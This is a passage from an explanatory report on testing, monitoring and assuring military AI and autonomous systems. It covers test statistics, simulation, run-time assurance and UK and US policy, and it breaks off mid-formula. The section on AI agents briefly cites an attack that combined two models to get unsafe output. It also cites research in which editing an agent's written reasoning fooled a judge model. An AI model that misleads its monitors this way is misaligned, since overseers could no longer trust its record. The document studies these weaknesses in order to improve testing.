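The hidden set guards against scores inflated by luck. Suppose the developers make 20 versions that are all really 95 percent accurate, and choose the one that scores highest on the shared test set. If the versions make unrelated errors, the winner will score about 96.3 percent on average. On new photographs of the same kind, it will score about 95 percent.

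A single score can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the software gets 950 of the 1,000 hidden photographs right:

| | Software reports a boat | Software reports no boat | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| No boat | 10 | 890 | 900 |

The accuracy is 95 percent, but the software misses 40 of the 100 boats. A program that never reported a boat would still be 90 percent accurate. Testers therefore also calculate recall, the share of boats that the software finds (60 percent), and precision, the share of its reports that are correct (86 percent). The recall is rough because it depends on only 100 photographs. If they are a random sample, the true recall could easily be from 50 to 70 percent.

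Even good figures may be weak evidence of the software's military value. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) notes that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations. For example, the 60 boats might all be large ones that a lookout would have spotted anyway.

### Three ways the score can be wrong

The most familiar problem is an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the boat software is 95 percent accurate by day and 70 percent accurate at night. If nine-tenths of the test photographs show daylight, the software scores 92.5 percent. A crew that flies half its patrols at night would get 82.5 percent. Testers can correct for this if they know when each photograph was taken, which is one reason the manual requires the context of the data to be documented. They cannot correct for conditions that are missing from the set.

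Wrong labels can make a worse program outscore a better one. Suppose the software is right about 98 percent of the photographs, but the labels are wrong for 4 percent. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the software agrees with the labels only about 94 percent of the time. A rival program that had learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes would agree with every label, although it would be right only 96 percent of the time. This misranking is most likely when the same people label the training and test photographs, so it helps to have someone else check a sample of the labels.

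The third problem is that the training data may include the test items or near copies of them. If the photographs are frames from a video and developers divide them at random, one frame may go into the training set and the next, taken a thirtieth of a second later, into the test set. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 test photographs are near copies of training photographs. If the software gets all of those right but only 85 percent of the others, it scores 88 percent overall.

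The manual requires the independent set to have "no common instance" with the other sets. Neighbouring frames placed in different sets could satisfy that rule and still look almost identical. Dividing the data by flight is safer, because every frame from one flight then goes into the same set. Keeping test data separate is harder for language models, because developers train them on so much text that a tester may be unable to find out whether it included the test questions or answers.

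### Why a moving machine needs other tests

All three problems affect moving machines too, but better data would not be enough to test them. Suppose a drone records video while a human pilot flies it between two buildings. Testers can give the video to a steering program and compare its commands with the pilot's. But if the program steers left where the pilot steered right, the next frame still shows the view from the right. Testers cannot tell from the recording whether the drone would have recovered or hit a wall, so they cannot tell whether small errors would compound.

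Recordings are useful for testing parts of the machine. A detector that misses trucks in stored video will probably miss them in flight, and finding that out on a computer costs much less than a crash. Testers then need a setup in which the machine's actions affect what happens next.

| Test | What is real | What it adds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | The sensor readings | Cheap tests that anyone can repeat exactly | Effects of the machine's own actions |
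| Simulation | The software | Thousands of closed-loop runs, including dangerous ones | Anything the simulated world omits or gets wrong |
| Hardware-in-the-loop trial | The software and the onboard electronics | Delays and faulty connections | Errors in the simulated world |
| Range trial | The whole machine and its surroundings | Real weather, wear and radio interference | Rare failures, and conditions absent from the range |

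In a simulation, the simulator calculates what the drone's sensors would record and sends this to the steering software. The software returns a command, the simulator calculates where the command would take the drone, and the cycle repeats. The Defense Science Board recommended running thousands of random but realistic scenarios in this way and comparing the results statistically with the required standard. It reported that Israeli Aerospace Industries had already done this with Gazebo, a simulator for robots.

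A desktop simulator can pause until the steering software produces an output, but a real drone keeps moving. A hardware-in-the-loop trial therefore connects the drone's actual onboard computer to the simulated world. This can reveal that the computer is too slow, or that the model performs worse after developers compressed it to fit. The manual tells testers to consider compression and conversion when a model moves to a different platform.

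A range trial tests the whole machine outdoors, where it can run into problems that nobody thought to simulate. US law requires field tests of weapons under "realistic combat conditions", but testers may still choose conditions that are too easy. According to Steckler, the US military fielded Switchblade attack drones relatively quickly, but limited initial testing left them unprepared for the jamming in Ukraine and they performed poorly.

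Full trials are also slow and expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing and evaluation account for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. The Navy awarded the contract for the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, in 2012. The helicopter first flew about a year later, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Even after six years of development and testing, accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and the Navy decided in 2024 to get rid of it.

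CNAS argues that the Pentagon could test more efficiently if its safety policies accounted for the different risks of uncrewed systems. Losing a large drone can still be expensive, but it puts no crew at risk. Testers could therefore try some manoeuvres that would be unacceptable with a pilot on board, as long as they kept people on the ground out of the way.

### How many trials are enough

A machine that completes every trial may still fail later. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability that it completes *n* independent trials without a failure is

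(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Testers often ask how high *p* could be before such a perfect record became surprising, meaning that it would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00, to two decimal places. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

To show with 95 percent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, they need about 4,700 in total.

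| Trials without a failure | 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | About 10 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

A small detector like the nano version of YOLO26 can get through 3,000 trials on recorded images in about two minutes. Flying 3,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) would take more than a century at the X-62A's pace of 21 test flights in about ten months.

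Cheap drones are an exception. At an invented price of $800 each, 3,000 one-way drones would cost $2.4 million, which an army could afford if it planned to buy hundreds of thousands of them. Steckler reports that Ukraine uses roughly 9,000 drones a day, so its forces fly 3,000 sorties about every eight hours. Combat flights are poor tests, though, because crews may not know whether a lost drone failed or the enemy shot it down.

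Ukraine has cut its approval time for uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler that if a product goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". That policy makes sense for a cheap drone with a pilot, because a failure usually means losing one drone, but it is worse for a weapon that can attack its own side.

### When 3,000 trials are not 3,000

The 3/*n* rule requires independent trials that represent the conditions of use. Suppose 3,000 test images come from 30 flights, 100 from each. Images from one flight share weather, camera and terrain, so if the detector handles one correctly, it will probably handle the next correctly too. In the extreme case, the detector gets every image from a flight right or every image wrong. The 3,000 images then count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent.

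Most cases are less extreme. Statisticians often estimate the effective number of trials as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*),

where *m* is the number of images per flight and *r* is the correlation between results on the same flight, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With *m* = 100 and a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 images are worth about 275 independent ones. The upper bound is then about 1.1 percent, eleven times what a simple count suggests.

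Test flights have the same problem, since 3,000 flights over a dry range will not reveal that a drone's software fails in heavy rain. Testers could repeat the flights in other conditions, but the number needed grows quickly. Day or night, rain or dry weather, and jamming or no jamming make eight combinations. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 flights in each, or 24,000 in total.

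The comparison between images and sorties therefore supports the claim about moving systems, but cost explains part of the difference. Software that works on stored data can also have too few independent examples. An army may have millions of helicopter sensor readings but records of only a dozen gearbox failures.

### How to check a simulator

Flying thousands of sorties is usually impractical, so testers rely on simulated runs, which are only as accurate as the simulator. If it makes fog too thin, a million runs will all contain the same mistake. The Board's answer was to check the simulator against real trials of "corner cases", unusual combinations near the limits of what the system should handle. It makes sense to choose these cases and record the simulator's predictions before carrying out the real trials and comparing the results. If testers make the predictions afterwards, they can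 adjust the simulator until it matches the results.

Suppose the simulator predicts that a drone will miss a landing pad in strong wind 5 percent of the time. In 20 real attempts, the drone misses four times. If the prediction were right, four or more misses would happen in only about 1.6 percent of sets of 20 attempts, so the simulator is probably too optimistic. One miss in 20 would match the prediction, but it would also fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent.

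A few real flights can show that a simulator is inaccurate more easily than they can confirm that it is accurate. Comparing measurements from simulated and real flights helps, because each flight gives only one pass or fail result but thousands of readings of position, speed and motor power. The readings are not independent of one another, but they can show where the simulated drone starts to behave differently from the real one.

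A simulator can also become outdated. The Board found that some Pentagon programmes built models to compare designs early on, then failed to update them as the design changed. Such a simulator might represent an old version of a drone. The Board also wanted the department to obtain the full source of all models and data, which would let its own testers look for errors.

### Software that keeps learning

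The Board called the department's testing methods "inadequate" for software that learns and adapts. Such software can give different answers as it gains experience, and the new answers may be better, so testers have no fixed set of correct answers to check against. Its behaviour can also depend on the order of all the inputs it has received. With ten kinds of input, there are ten billion possible histories of just ten inputs.

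The Board wanted testing to continue throughout the software's life, in short cycles of building, testing and changing. It thought the department made this harder by strongly separating developmental testing, during design, from operational testing, closer to use. It suggested starting with logistics software because an expert can quickly check a supply plan against the available stock and the customer's request. If an update made the plans worse, users could go back to the earlier version.

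The Board chose logistics planning because the task has clear measures of success, not because it is an example of autonomy at rest. It hoped to apply the lessons to harder cases later. It also warned that groups of machines can behave unexpectedly even when none of them learns. In its advice on testing, the Board focused more on learning and group behaviour than on its own division between systems at rest and in motion.

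Freezing a model removes part of the difficulty, but the world still changes, which is one reason armed forces also need to monitor systems after fielding them.

### Does US guidance separate the two categories?

Current Pentagon guidance separates the categories in some places and combines them in others. DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational testing of both "AI-enabled and autonomous" systems. It bases the amount of testing on risk, and the tests vary with the model's role and how people use it. A headquarters program and an armed drone therefore come under the same manual but need not undergo the same tests.

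As issued in December 2024, the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It does not apply to generative AI, such as language models, or to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for good results. The department intends to extend the manual to both when test methods for them mature. For now, its procedures do not cover the chatbots on GenAI.mil or the language model in Maven, although other testing rules can still apply to them.

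The Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) in February and the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) in September. Slides by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, also list separate guides for AI systems and autonomous systems. According to the slides, manuals set out what the department requires, and guidebooks help practitioners do it.

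The September guidebook divides systems in nearly the same way as the Board. It covers systems that act independently and "physically in the real world in some way", and leaves out business systems and decision aids that do not act physically. Its reason for giving the first group special attention is that when a machine takes physical actions without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

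That reason also applies to some software that does not act physically. The Board's automated cyber-response would cut off connections without waiting for a person, so its designers and testers would also carry much of the responsibility for safety. But the program seems to fall outside the guidebook, because the guidebook's examples of domains are ground, water, air and space. The program's testers would still find advice on assurance and adversarial testing useful.

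Older institutions also tend to organise testing around vehicles. According to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of a study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), the Air Force Test Center began in 1951 as an effort to standardise testing, cope with rapid growth in the number and types of aircraft, and reduce accidents. The centre still tests crewed and uncrewed aircraft, and equipment such as flight controls and munitions. That experience is more directly useful for AI that flies a jet than for AI that drafts a plan.

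### The 2025 cuts to the test office

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74 percent to its operational test office's staff and 80 percent to the office's budget, according to Steckler. The budget per remaining employee would therefore fall by almost a quarter.

The armed forces' own agencies plan and carry out operational tests. The office oversees them, and under the manual its director must approve exceptions to the procedures for systems on its oversight list. The cuts therefore weaken an independent check but do not end testing. They may also delay the promised procedures for generative AI and reinforcement learning, since the same office wrote the manual.

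Two former directors of testing warned that the cuts could leave troops with new tools that fail when they are most needed. Steckler agrees that this is a serious risk but does not say it has already happened. The Switchblade's initial testing came before the cuts, so its problems do not show whether the warning is right.

The effect so far is unclear and may remain hard to measure. Fewer inspectors will probably find fewer faults, so the number of reported problems could fall even as the weapons get worse. A better measure would be how often fielded systems fail in ways a realistic test should have revealed, but those failures may take years to appear.

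### Testing AI agents

Tests on recorded data can also predict the behaviour of AI agents poorly, even though agents have no body. A tester can record an agent's session, including every file it opened, and run the agent again with the saved files in place of live ones. If the agent now tries to open a file that it did not open the first time, the recording cannot supply it. The same problem arose with the drone video, where the program turned left but the camera had gone right.

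Richard and colleagues examined how well current testing methods suit agents in military command and control. They reviewed 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. For each method, they asked what it assumes about the system under test. They also interviewed a dozen experts in July and August 2026. They arrived at eight assumptions, which are simplified below.

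| Assumption | What testers rely on | How an agent can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded behaviour | They can sort actions into groups and test examples from each | It combines tools in ways that nobody listed |
| Known inputs | They know what the system will receive | It chooses its own sources |
| Fixed connections | Its tools and databases stay the same after testing | It gains new tools or works with new agents |
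| Repeatable behaviour | Trials are independent samples of a stable process | Early differences change later steps, and memory links one run to the next |
| Current evidence | Results remain valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new software version |
| Stable objective | The goal stays the same during a test | It changes its priorities as the situation develops |
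| Predictable assembly | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | It passes ordinary language to another agent, which may misread it |
| Effective supervision | A person understands the system and has the time and authority to intervene | It works too quickly or opaquely for a person to follow |

The paper concludes that agents weaken all eight. One of its examples shows why sorting actions into groups can fail. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes moving the unit that protects the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Both actions reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in the same group, test only the harmless one and approve both.

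An AI agent may move a task up its priority list because new intelligence arrived or because it misread the commander's intention. The new list can look the same in both cases, so a test that checks only the final output cannot show whether the change was a useful adjustment or a mistake.

Testing agents separately may not be enough either. The paper cites an experiment in which an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 percent of the time from each of two models alone, and 43 percent of the time by combining them. The experiment was a deliberate attack, not a trial of a military system, but it shows that models that pass separate tests can still be unsafe when used together.

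The assumption of repeatable behaviour matters for the 3/*n* rule, which allows for random variation but requires independent runs. If testers erase an agent's memory and restore the same files before every run, the runs can be independent even when the answers differ. The steps within a run are not independent, so 30 runs of 100 steps do not count as 3,000 trials. If the agent keeps its memory between runs, a mistake in one run can also affect later runs.

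If testers erase the agent's memory, they measure a blank agent, but the one that officers use may have six weeks of notes, including its own guesses stored alongside facts. The usual rule of testing again after a declared update would not apply, because the software version would be the same.

Persistent memory contributes to at least four of the eight problems in the paper: repeatability, current evidence, assembly and supervision. Restricting it would therefore make an agent much easier to test. It would also make the agent less useful, for instance when one watch officer hands over to another and wants the system to retain a record of what happened overnight.

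Grading is also difficult because people cannot read thousands of long records of an agent's actions, so developers often ask a second language model to judge them. Richard and colleagues cite research in which changing only an agent's written reasoning, and not its actions, raised the judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 percent. This is another case of the wrong-label problem, except that a model supplies the labels. The paper recommends using such judges to explore results and decide what people should examine first, but not to certify a system.

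The paper's evidence is mostly indirect. It infers the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, not from an operational test. It relies on public documents, so classified programmes may have solved some of the problems, and on interviews with experts chosen through personal contacts. It largely leaves methods for assessing human supervision to future work. The paper makes a strong case that the assumptions need checking but does not measure how often they fail, so "weaken" is a better word than "break".

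It recommends narrower claims about agents, such as that an agent is fit for one defined role or that a separate check will block certain actions, and does not conclude that agents are untestable. Testers could reasonably examine the claim that an agent finds spare parts correctly in 12 named databases, with its memory cleared each morning, but not the claim that it gives commanders good advice. If someone connected a thirteenth database, the agent would be outside the test conditions, and the testers would have to decide which results still applied.

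## Keeping a system within limits after it is fielded

Testing before fielding misses some faults, so armed forces also need ways to catch and correct errors in use. The case for stricter treatment of moving systems rests partly on the premise that catching and correcting errors is harder when a machine moves. This is true of a missile in flight, but it is often easier to write a safety limit for a vehicle than for a program that produces reports.

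The Defense Science Board distinguished between trustworthiness at design time and at run time. At design time, engineers build and test a system so that it should behave properly on its missions. At run time, people or other machines check whether it does, and act if it does not. The Board called variations in operation "inevitable", so it wanted designers to make run-time checks possible from the start.

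### Correcting software that works on stored data

The first requirement is to know exactly which software is running. Version control records every version of a model, together with the data and settings that affect its output. For the Army recruiters' assistant, the record would cover the language model, its instructions and every manual it can consult, because a new manual can change an answer as much as a new model can.

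The Pentagon now requires something similar for software that programmers write with the help of AI. Since September 8, 2026, teams have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

An unchanged model can also get worse as the world around it changes, which engineers call drift. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. Analysts can look for drift in the inputs, for example by comparing this month's vibration readings with those in the training data. This can give an early warning, but unusual readings do not always lead to wrong answers. Checking the model's answers is more direct but slower, because someone first has to find out what the right answers were.

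The gearbox model in the earlier example raised 65 alerts, and 16 were correct. Suppose the fleet changes its lubricant, and mechanics find only six real faults behind the next 65 alerts. If about one alert in four were still correct, a result of six or fewer would occur only about once in 700 times. That is a good reason to investigate but not proof of drift, because fewer gearboxes may be failing. Failures that the model has started to miss produce no alerts, so they are found only in scheduled inspections or in flight.

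CSIS recommends that contracts state what will trigger a decision about retraining and who will make it. Its triggers include signs of drift, incident reports from operators and significant changes in the operational environment. Without such terms, a busy team can keep putting off the decision.

Before an update goes into use, testers can rerun the old cases, a practice software engineers call regression testing. Suppose the existing boat detector gets 950 of 1,000 stored photographs right and its replacement gets 960. The replacement may have corrected 30 old mistakes and made 20 new ones. If most of the new mistakes involve small boats at dusk, a crew that patrols at dusk may be better off with the old version.

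Training a model on new data can damage a skill it already has, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Testers can find the damage in minutes by comparing the old and new versions photograph by photograph. They should still add new photographs from time to time, because developers who keep seeing the same failures will start to tune the model to them.

If an update turns out to be faulty, an administrator can restore the previous version. On a central server, this can take minutes and reach every user at once. It takes longer when the model runs on laptops or ships, because copies that are out of contact stay in use.

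### When people have already acted

Restoring the old version of a program does not correct the answers the faulty version has already given. Suppose a program drafts 40 intelligence summaries a day and each goes to ten people. If a bad update puts a serious error in 2 percent of them and nobody notices for 30 days, 24 wrong summaries will have gone out. To trace them, an administrator would need a log of which version wrote each summary and a list of who received it. Even then, some readers will have copied the error into their own reports.

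A correction reportedly came just in time when US commanders called off the boarding of the Chinese ship, but corrections can also come too late. Cole and Wilkinson (2026) write in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that in the school strike in Iran, an algorithm reportedly identified the target and the people overseeing it did not notice that the data were out of date.

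An error in stored-data software is easy to undo only until someone acts on it. The time available to correct it depends on how people use the output, not on whether the software controls a physical machine.

### How run-time assurance works

A moving machine may have only seconds between an error and a crash, which is too little time for an administrator to restore an older version. Run-time assurance therefore puts the means of correction on the machine itself. Suppose an army is testing a drone with a new navigation program and wants to keep it inside the fence around a test range. The arrangement has five parts:

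1. The complex controller is the navigation program. It may include a trained model whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.
2. The safety limit is a condition that the drone must not break. In this case, it must not cross the fence.
3. The monitor is a small program that uses the drone's position and speed to calculate, many times a second, whether the drone can still stop in time.
4. The switch disconnects the complex controller when the drone is about to run out of room.
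5. The trusted backup is a simple routine that brakes and hovers. The complex controller gets control back once the drone is safely away from the fence.

The monitor has to act well before the drone reaches the fence. If the drone's speed is *v*, its brakes take effect after a delay *τ*, and they slow it at a rate *a*, its stopping distance is

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*).

A system moving at 20 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, travels 10 + 40 = 50 metres before it stops. At half the speed, it travels 5 + 10 = 15 metres. The monitor therefore needs a different threshold for each speed, plus a margin for errors in the measured position.

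The monitor needs no information about how the navigation program works, which matters for evidence as well as for safety. Suppose the navigation program heads for the fence on 1 flight in 100, and the system of monitor, switch and backup fails 1 time in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the drone crosses the fence on 1 flight in 100,000.

By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 300,000 flights without a crossing to show this directly. They would need about 300 flights on which the program stays clear of the fence and 3,000 successful activations of the safety system to support the two separate figures. They can provoke many activations in a single flight.

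The arrangement protects only against crossing the fence. If the navigation program is poor, the backup may take over so often that the drone never finishes its mission.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works in much the same way, except that the complex controller is usually a human pilot and the limit is the ground. DefenceTalk reports that the system begins an automatic recovery when impact with the terrain is imminent. The aircraft rolls upright and pulls up. Defence Blog adds that the system runs in the background and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it. The override is sensible when the pilot is conscious, since the pilot may be able to see that the software is wrong.

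The system is meant to prevent accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after becoming distracted or unconscious. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, these account for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 percent of them. These figures imply that it could prevent about 74 percent of all F-16 fatalities. However, the laboratory developed the system, and the 98 percent figure describes its capability rather than results measured in the fleet.

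Testing ended in the autumn of 2010. Air Combat Command, which oversees US fighter units, reports that the tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups with no failures. If the pull-ups were independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 0.18 percent. But there were about 16 pull-ups per flight, so they were not fully independent. Counting each flight as one trial would give a bound of about 2.9 percent, and a fair figure lies between the two.

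By 2016 the software was on more than 600 F-16s, and Air Combat Command counted four pilots saved. The Air Force Research Laboratory gives a later total of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Its page is undated, so the total may have risen since. The system also went into the F-35 in 2019.

One case shows how little time there can be. Fighter Sweep, a website for aviation enthusiasts, describes a student pilot whose jet went out of control at about 17,000 feet. The recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. At that speed, a jet pointing straight down would descend 8,760 feet in about eight seconds. The episode lasted just under 30 seconds, and a pilot can be incapacitated for far longer.

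These saves are more convincing than the maintenance accidents the Army and Navy say they avoided, because it is fairly clear that a jet diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot would have crashed. But a count of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate.

Even a simple backup system needs maintenance. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that after Auto GCAS entered service, the squadron that had tested it was still testing fixes for problems found in the field.

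### Hazards that a monitor cannot cover

Auto GCAS has a limit that is easy to define, because pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground, and a backup that is nearly always safer than carrying on. Many safety systems lack these advantages.

A monitor that checks only speed, height and position cannot detect a wrongly chosen target. Suppose a guided drone mistakes an ambulance for an army truck. It flies smoothly towards the ambulance, at a permitted speed and inside the permitted area, so the monitor detects no violation. To stop the attack, the monitor would have to recognise the ambulance, which the main software has just failed to do.

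A second detector, trained on different pictures, might catch some of these mistakes. But it would be another complex model with its own errors, and engineers could not check it as thoroughly as a small program. Limits on place and time help more. An army can block attacks outside one valley or after midnight, which reduces the number of wrong targets within reach, though the drone can still hit the wrong vehicle within those limits.

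Cole and Wilkinson write that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. This is reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of a weapon killing civilians with no human involvement. The deaths may have happened without any fault in how the drone flew.

A monitor is also only as reliable as its sensors. If an enemy's false GPS signal shifts the test drone's measured position by 200 metres, the navigation program and the monitor both use the wrong position, and the drone may cross the real fence before either reacts. Their failures are then not independent, so the figure of 1 in 100,000 does not apply. Drift in inertial navigation causes a similar problem by gradually using up the monitor's margin.

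Some machines have no safe fallback action. Stopping is safe for a drone over an empty range, but not for a drone boat among other vessels or a ground robot under fire.

Run-time assurance can also work for software without a physical body. In the earlier cyber-defence example, one mistake led a program to disconnect 201 machines. A separate monitor could block the program from disconnecting more than ten machines an hour without approval. The mistake would still do some damage, but the damage would not spread through the whole network.

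Such a limit is much harder to write for a chatbot that reports on a ship's cargo. The limit would have to require the report to be true, and no small program can check that. A program can therefore catch the drone approaching a fence more easily than it can catch the chatbot's errors, even though the drone is moving.

### Frozen models, learning models and updates

Test results stay useful longest for a frozen model. If the software, hardware and conditions of use have not changed since last year, last year's tests still apply.

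A model that learns in use can adapt to snow or a new kind of decoy without an update from its developers. But if 100 drones learn separately, the army soon has 100 untested versions, and a good result from one is weaker evidence about the others.

Developers can compromise by collecting data in the field, retraining the model at a base and releasing a new frozen version. Testers can then examine a fixed model, although the drones must run the old version in the meantime.

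After each update, someone has to decide which earlier test results still apply. Testers can repeat the old tests on software that reads stored photographs, but they need new simulations and new flights for a drone because recordings of old flights are not enough. Frequent updates are therefore more expensive to test on moving systems, which is a better reason to treat these systems separately than the fact that they can crash.

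Run-time assurance reduces the retesting needed after a software change. When developers replace the test drone's navigation program, they need to test how well the new one navigates, but they can still rely on earlier tests of the monitor, switch and backup if those parts and the drone's hardware are unchanged. Testers also need to check that the new program cannot interfere with those parts, for example by overloading a computer they share.

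According to CSIS, the European Defence Agency noted in 2025 that military AI needs updating too often for every update to go through a full qualification cycle. CSIS proposes a faster route for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data for the same kind of operation. Material changes, such as a new model architecture or a new operational setting, would not be eligible.

That is a sensible division, but routine retraining can also cause catastrophic forgetting. It would be safer to let an update take the faster route only after it passes the regression tests, however small the change looks to its developers.

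### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. For the test drone, the claim could be: "Flying at up to 20 metres per second, the drone will not cross the range fence." The argument is that the monitor takes over 60 metres from the fence, the drone needs 50 metres to stop, and the other 10 metres allow for errors in the measured position. The evidence (all invented) might look like this:

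| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would reopen the question |
|---|---|---|
| The measured position is right to within 10 metres | Ground radar tracked 40 flights | Jamming, spoofing or a new receiver |
| The switch and brakes respond within half a second | 3,000 bench trials without a failure | A slower onboard computer |
| The drone then stops within 40 metres | 60 braking tests at full speed | A heavier battery |

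The table shows where the evidence is weakest. Sixty successful braking tests support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 5 percent, which is far worse than the rate the bench trials suggest for the electronics. The table also shows which tests to repeat after a change. A heavier battery would require repeating the tests in one row, while a new camera for the navigation program may not require repeating any.

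*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes explicit claims of this kind for the US Department of Defense. Evidence could range from the origin of the training data to cybersecurity test reports. The process has three phases: preparing for assurance, establishing it and maintaining it throughout operations. The last phase matters because a sound assurance case for the drone could be out of date within a month.

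Assurance cases have limits. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with people involved in certification. Ideally, different auditors would reach the same verdict on the same case, but objective criteria are hard to agree on, and guidelines for structuring a case differ. Auditors need expertise in both safety and data science. Suppliers may want to keep secret the details that the manufacturer and operator need for a complete case. A tidy argument can also make thin evidence look stronger than it is, so an auditor should check the tests as well as the logic.

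### What JSP 936 requires

Britain's main policy on AI in defence is Joint Service Publication 936. Its first part, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), uses "must" for what staff are required to do and "should" for good practice. Version 1.1, from November 2024, appears to be the latest public version. The ministry committed to a review at least every two years, so one is due by November 2026.

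The directive divides AI systems in nearly the same way as the Board does. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the text, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), robotic and autonomous systems are physical platforms that typically move to achieve an outcome, while digital systems take in data and give information to a person or another system. The ministry acknowledges that the line between the two is blurred, and notes that digital systems' mistakes may be more subtle because their output is typically not physical.

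A few rules depend on whether the AI works on stored data or in a live, moving system. Staff must state clearly when they have used AI to produce a document or image. If they buy a civilian robot, they must identify how military conditions differ from those it was designed for, and test the AI for any drop in performance.

Most of the rules on errors in use apply to both classes:

- Teams must monitor a system's performance, and check that it is still operating in the conditions for which it was designed.
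- After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new.
- If they expect a system to learn in use, their plans should include how they will control the changes and maintain confidence in it.
- They must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, until people at the appropriate level have reviewed it.

Staff rate the likelihood and impact of the ethical risks of each use on a five-level scale, and the rating determines who must approve that use.

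| Risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a top civil servant, or exceptionally ministers |
| Major | A body that covers the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The branch concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate the decision |

The ministry gives special attention to AI that helps to apply force, and to novel and contentious uses. It also names personnel software as an example of AI that needs extra governance, because it directly affects people. Under this approach, a targeting program could need a minister's approval, while a robot that carries boxes around a depot might need only a local decision.

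The rating measures residual risk, the risk that remains if the safeguards work as intended. This rewards teams for adding a good monitor, but a team that trusts its monitor too much may rate the risk too low and send the system to too junior an official. An independent check of the safeguards would help most in such cases.

Each major branch must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that the branch's AI projects have appropriate assurance. The branch's board must also send the second permanent secretary a statement of ethical assurance every year, backed by evidence that auditors can check. When a system passes from its developers to its users, the receiving organisation's officer must understand and accept the risk.

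The ministry describes much of the directive as an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were unfinished in 2024. Some have since appeared. Whittaker, in *AI and Defence*, describes a Defence AI Centre handbook with templates for recording a model's purpose, performance and limitations. The handbook presents assurance as a repeated cycle rather than a single check. But CSIS finds that the requirements for monitoring and continuing assurance have not yet become concrete contract terms, so a supplier may not be obliged to pay for either.

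The rule on labelling documents has a practical gap too. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This does not necessarily break the directive, which exempts common office tools when the risk is low and does not require a central list. But if one version of a chatbot proved unreliable, the ministry could withdraw it within minutes and still not know which policies staff had used it to help write.

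## How much time people have to review or stop an action

The third and last reason for treating moving systems more strictly is that people have less time to intervene. A drone in its final dive leaves little time to stop it, but people who check the output of software on a server can also run out of time if the software produces more than they can read.

### What a person can see, do and finish in time

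The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" are more useful when defined by what a person can see and do, and how long they have to review or stop an action.

| Role | Can see | Can do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The proposed action and the evidence for it | Approve or reject it | Until the chance to act has gone |
| On the loop | The system's status and what it is doing | Stop or override it | From the first visible sign of a mistake until the effect |
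| Out of the loop | Nothing useful after launch | Nothing after launch | Only the time before launch |

If any of the three is missing, the person holds the role in name only. An officer who must approve every strike but sees only a name and a score has no way to find a mistake. Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues similarly in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that someone can press the button that releases a weapon without understanding the weapon or the situation well enough to control it meaningfully.

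For a person on the loop, stopping a mistake works only if

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(act) ≤ *t*(available).

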